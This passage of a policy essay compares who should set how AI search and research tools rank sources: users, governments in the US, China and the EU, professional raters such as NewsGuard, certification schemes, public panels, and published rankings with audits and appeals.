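Users have a good claim to set the ranking, since they live with the consequences of a bad answer and know what they need the answer for. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains how they can choose sources in the company's research tool. The user selects "Sites" and enters the websites she wants. The tool then searches only those sites, unless she turns on a second setting that gives them more weight but still lets it search the rest of the web. She can edit the research plan before the tool starts and change its sources while it runs. In workspaces for companies and universities, administrators decide who can use the tool and which connected apps it can draw on.

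These controls help people who know where the evidence is. A patient who adds the Food and Drug Administration's website might get the agency's review of a drug's trials as well as the maker's label. But the setting works by website, and the agency's site carries both documents, so she can't use it to prefer the review. It also doesn't alert her to relevant sites she has never heard of.

The greater risk is that people will pick sources that agree with them. In 2009 the psychologist William Hart and colleagues combined decades of experiments in which people chose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. People moderately preferred the supportive information, but this preference weakened or reversed when the challenging information would help them reach a goal. An investor with money at stake may therefore choose better sources than someone who wants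 to win an argument.

A parent who already distrusts vaccines could restrict the tool to three campaign websites and get a report that has a citation for every claim and looks as thorough as one drawn from the whole web. A developer can reduce this danger without taking the choice away by having the tool print the restriction at the top of the report, with one line on whether other sources disagree. Giving the chosen sites more weight by default is also safer than excluding all others.

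### The American rule on federal purchases

Governments can compel companies to follow a rule, and voters can remove a government that abuses that power. But governments are also among the most interested parties, since they have a stake in what people believe about their conduct.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The White House's official text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that can distort AI output. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him at the signing: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models."

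The requirements are milder than the speech. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes that it also allows exceptions for national security systems. Agencies should buy only models that meet two principles, which Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) sets out:

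- *Truth-seeking.* Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- *Ideological neutrality.* Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, although GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* mentions an exception for judgments that a user explicitly asks for.

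The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the details in a December 2025 memo. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to create a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Vendors must supply information about their models, but Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter explaining the rules to its purchasing staff.

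Neither principle names a preferred source. Like OpenAI's Spec, the principles leave "reliable" undefined, but here the agency that pays for the model interprets the word. Suppose a health department employee asks a model whether vaccines cause autism, and it correctly answers that they don't. A colleague who accepts the CDC's rewritten page could report that answer as a failure to acknowledge uncertainty. The principles don't require the department to agree with the complaint, but the department's political leaders wrote the page.

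There is no public record of a complaint like this. The order could still affect people who never use a government system, because developers are unlikely to train a separate model for each customer. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) points out that the government buys enough software to influence the whole industry. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that embarrass the administration, even if nobody asks it to.

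### China's rules on content and training sources

China regulates both the output of public-facing models and their training data. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to people in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites the overthrow of the state or damages its image. They must use training data from lawful sources and take steps to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

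In 2024, a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee added a numerical rule. Developers should check a sample of a source before collecting text from it, and shouldn't use the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal or unhealthy" information. The document's list of risks includes threats to the political system as well as ordinary harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. An accurate newspaper that often reported on banned subjects could fail, while a state newspaper that left those subjects out would pass.

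China's internet regulator ranks news sources even more directly, through a list of outlets whose news other sites may republish. The 2021 version had 1,358 names and left out Caixin, a financial magazine known for its investigations. The list covers republishing rather than chatbots, but it affects which articles are widely copied, and language models give extra weight to repeated claims. The list may partly explain why Waight and colleagues found so much scripted state news in Chinese training data.

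The Chinese rules address some real problems, including illegal personal data and material that teaches people to commit crimes. But they are a weak way to rank sources because the government defines what counts as harmful, benefits from the definition, and gives a disqualified source no independent court in which to contest it. If a model obeyed such a law, OpenAI's Spec would require it to tell the user what type of information it had left out and why. But if a law only required the model to put official pages first, the model would leave nothing out, so it isn't clear that the user would be notified.

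### European rules on platforms and media

European law mostly regulates the process large companies use to rank content and lets them decide what comes first. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks they pose to public debate and pay for an independent audit every year. Platform users can complain when a company removes their posts or makes them less visible, and can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

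Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to let media organisations declare that they are editorially independent and answer to a regulator or a recognised press code. If a platform accepts the declaration, it must normally give the outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting its content for breaking the platform's terms. The Act does not give the outlet a right to a high ranking.

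An AI search tool doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The strictest duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, which it can do once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But the 24-hour rule applies only to platforms, so if ChatGPT were designated as a search engine, a newspaper that disappeared from its answers would have fewer rights than one that disappeared from a social media feed.

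The EU has also excluded sources outright. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, and the Commission interpreted the ban as requiring search engines to remove them from results. The ban was a political decision about specific outlets, but the Council of the EU had to publish it with reasons, and RT France could challenge it in the EU's General Court, which upheld it.

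| Rules | Who has to follow them | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB memo | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Names no preferred sources, but the agency judges the answers |
| Chinese measures and technical document | Public AI services in mainland China | Excludes sources before training |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms, with extra duties for the largest platforms and search engines | Requires explanations and audits |
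| European Media Freedom Act | Very large platforms | Gives media outlets notice and a hearing |

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Professional raters can examine sources more closely than a developer's staff could, and they can publish their reasons. NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering information responsibly. NewsGuard asks a site for comment before publishing criticism of it, and changes the score when the site fixes a problem.

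NewsGuard's criteria give little weight to conflicts of interest. Disclosing ownership and funding earns 7.5 points, as does labelling adverts. Identifying who is in charge, along with their possible conflicts, earns 5, as does naming the writers. A site that failed all four but passed everything else would still score 75 out of 100, which NewsGuard labels "generally credible". Few sites that hide their owners would pass all the other criteria, but a disciplined company could run one that did.

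Some evidence suggests that ratings like these aren't arbitrary. In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings covering more than 11,000 websites and found that they agreed closely. This agreement is weaker evidence if the raters share assumptions about what good journalism looks like, but it still makes it less likely that any one company's bias determines the scores.

NewsGuard sells its data to advertisers and technology companies, so it gains when they worry about misinformation. It also depends on governments not interfering with it. Some conservatives accuse it of marking down right-wing outlets. It denies this, pointing to its published criteria and to conservative sites with high scores. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman had criticised the company, demanded many of its internal documents for an inquiry into advertising boycotts.

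Later that year the commission approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the combined company not steer adverts away from outlets because of their politics. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, asked for broader wording. The final condition also restricted the use of lists based on outlets' journalistic standards, although individual advertisers could still make their own choices. NewsGuard sued the commission in early 2026, arguing that it was punishing the company for its opinions.

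The commission's stated concern has some merit. If the few advertising groups that control most ad spending all follow one private list, a low score can ruin an outlet that has broken no law. The same could happen if a few AI companies all followed one list. But an agency whose leaders dislike particular ratings is a poor choice to correct them. The dispute also shows that an outside rater can be independent of developers and still be vulnerable to pressure.

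### Two other ways to rate a source

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started in 2018, turned good practice into a published European standard that covers matters such as ownership, editorial independence and corrections. An outlet assesses itself against the standard, publishes the result and can then pay an outside auditor to certify it. The scheme does not judge articles. Microsoft has used it as a signal in Bing.

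Certifying outlets on their procedures gives politicians less to object to, since the auditor checks whether a corrections policy exists and not whether a story was right. For the same reason, certification is weak evidence of accuracy. An outlet could follow every procedure and still misreport a drug trial. Small publishers may lack the time or money to get certified, so a system that rewarded certification might favour large ones. The auditors also depend on the outlets for income, as financial auditors depend on the companies they audit.

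For health, YouTube turned to the US National Academy of Medicine, a nonprofit body that advises on medical questions. The academy gathered an expert panel with funding from Google, YouTube's parent company, and the panel published its criteria for credible sources in 2021. Under these criteria, sources should base their information on science, take steps to limit the influence of financial and other conflicts, and be open about their limits and errors. YouTube uses the criteria to decide which channels get a health-source label and a place in a special row of search results.

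The panel started with organisations that others already check, such as accredited hospitals, medical journals and government agencies. That was a sensible way to cover many sources quickly, but it relied on public accountability to keep government agencies accurate, which failed for the CDC's page on autism. The hospital that recommends its own operations would also qualify. The criteria mention conflicts of interest, but a label on a whole channel can't show which videos have one.

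Expert criteria still have a large advantage over a developer's unexplained choice, because anyone can read them and point to the part that failed.

### Asking the public

A developer could also ask ordinary people which sources they trust. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,000 Americans rate 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about many of them, but both rated mainstream outlets above sites known for false stories. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

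People tended to distrust outlets they had never heard of, including some good ones. That would be a serious fault in a system that ranks specialist sources, since few people have heard of the *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*. Crowds are probably better at spotting a disreputable website than at judging whether a respected company has slanted its trial.

AI companies have used public input for broader questions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback. In August 2025 OpenAI described another exercise, called collective alignment, in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to contested questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with the Model Spec, adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested, and declined or postponed others.

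In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It then trained an experimental model on the rules they chose. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on balanced, objective information. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias in tests.

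Neither exercise asked people to rank sources, and in both the company chose the participants, the method and what to do with the results. A panel has more influence if the company commits in advance to adopt its proposals or explain publicly why it won't. Panels would be most useful for questions of value, such as how much risk justifies a warning or whether a paid adviser deserves any benefit of the doubt. They are less suited to deciding whether one trial is better than another.

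### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong on the system, uneven on subjects | Weak on advertisers, partners and themselves | To customers, regulators and courts | Fast, if they accept that there is an error |
| Deployers | Often strong in their own field | Weak on their own products | To customers, who may not see the rule | Fast |
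| Users | Varies widely | Free of commercial pressure, but drawn to agreeable sources | They bear the cost themselves | Immediate, if they notice |
| Governments | Strong in specialist agencies | Weak on their own conduct | To voters and, in some countries, courts | Usually slow |
| Professional raters | Strong on publishers, weaker on single claims | Depends on who pays | To clients and public criticism | Days to months |
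| Public panels | Good on values, weak on technical evidence | Strong, apart from the organiser | Little | Slow |

Developers and governments have different weaknesses, which is a reason to divide the work. An outside auditor can judge developers, who are worst at judging themselves. Governments are worst at ranking their own documents, but they can require developers to publish a ranking without dictating its contents.

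### Publishing the ranking

Wikipedia shows that a detailed public ranking is possible. Its editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly argued about, and each entry links to the discussions behind it. The ratings can vary by subject and date. Editors had long rated CNET, a technology news site, as generally reliable. After the marketing company Red Ventures bought it in 2020, reports emerged that managers had pressed staff to please advertisers, and in 2022 the site began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Editors kept the "generally reliable" rating for articles from before October 2020 and gave later ones lower ratings. An AI system that followed the list could still cite a CNET review from 2015.

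The list isn't a neutral authority. Its editors are volunteers, the most persistent have more influence, and discussions can turn into political fights. But someone who thinks a rating is wrong can read the reasons for it and reopen the discussion, which nobody can do with a preference hidden in a model's weights.

Publishing the ranking criteria isn't enough on its own. Microsoft's help page *Learn More About How Scientific Research is used* explains how Bing chooses medical papers for its health answers. Bing favours peer-reviewed work and tags papers with at least ten citations, randomised trials and meta-analyses, and articles in high-impact journals. None of the tags shows who paid for the research. Microsoft says it ensures that "sponsored and biased studies don't influence the responses", but doesn't say how. Excluding all sponsored studies would rule out most trials of new drugs.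 If Microsoft excludes only studies it considers biased, readers need to know how it decides, because scores on a standard quality checklist don't explain why sponsored trials get more favourable results.

An open ranking also helps people who want to exploit it. If a developer announces that its system ranks documents on government websites highly, companies will put more of their claims into documents that governments post. Developers have a fair argument for keeping their spam filters secret, but a much weaker one for hiding general principles, since a company can't easily fake an outside trial or an audited account. A rule based on who could check a claim is harder to exploit than a list of favoured websites.

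### Auditing it

An auditor could test for favouritism using the method Song and colleagues used on shops. The auditor would give the system two equally good articles, one from a publisher with a licensing deal and one from a publisher without, and then swap the names. A system with no favouritism should pick the article under the licensed publisher's name about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the usual significance level, the auditor would need about 780 pairs, which a computer could process in a day. The same test would work for advertisers, the developer's own products and government departments that buy the model.

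The swap wouldn't reveal whether a developer had left a publisher out of the search index, because then no pair would ever reach the model. An auditor would also need to see which documents the system retrieved for a sample of real questions, with personal details removed. The developer might then decide which evidence the auditor could publish, as Anthropic did with METR. A law could give auditors the right to see the data and publish their conclusions. Payment is also a problem, because even under the Digital Services Act the companies hire and pay their auditors. Auditors would depend less on those companies if developers paid into a common fund and a separate body used it to hire the auditors.

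### A route of appeal

A source that ranks low should be able to find out why and point out mistakes. A small laboratory might discover that a system still treats it as part of a drug company that sold it years ago. The developer could correct such an error in a day, and an outside reviewer could decide cases where the developer and the source disagree.

Most appeals would probably come from organisations with something to sell, because they gain most from a higher position and can pay lawyers. Patients who get a slanted answer will rarely know it. If only sources can appeal, the ranking will gradually shift in favour of interested parties. Readers, researchers and consumer groups should therefore be able to argue that a source ranks too high. The reviewer should publish each decision with its reasons, and shouldn't accept popularity or official status alone as an argument.

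Appeals also take time, and some changes are urgent. When the CDC rewrote its page on autism, a developer would have needed to act within days, before any auditor or panel could meet. It could have directed the model to the older evidence as well as the new page, announced the change, and asked the reviewer to confirm or reverse it within a few weeks. But a developer might hesitate to lower the ranking of a government that buys its models and can investigate it. Acting would be easier under a standing rule that the developer had published before anyone knew which government it would affect. Whenever an official page reversed its position without new research, the system would report both positions and the reason for the change.
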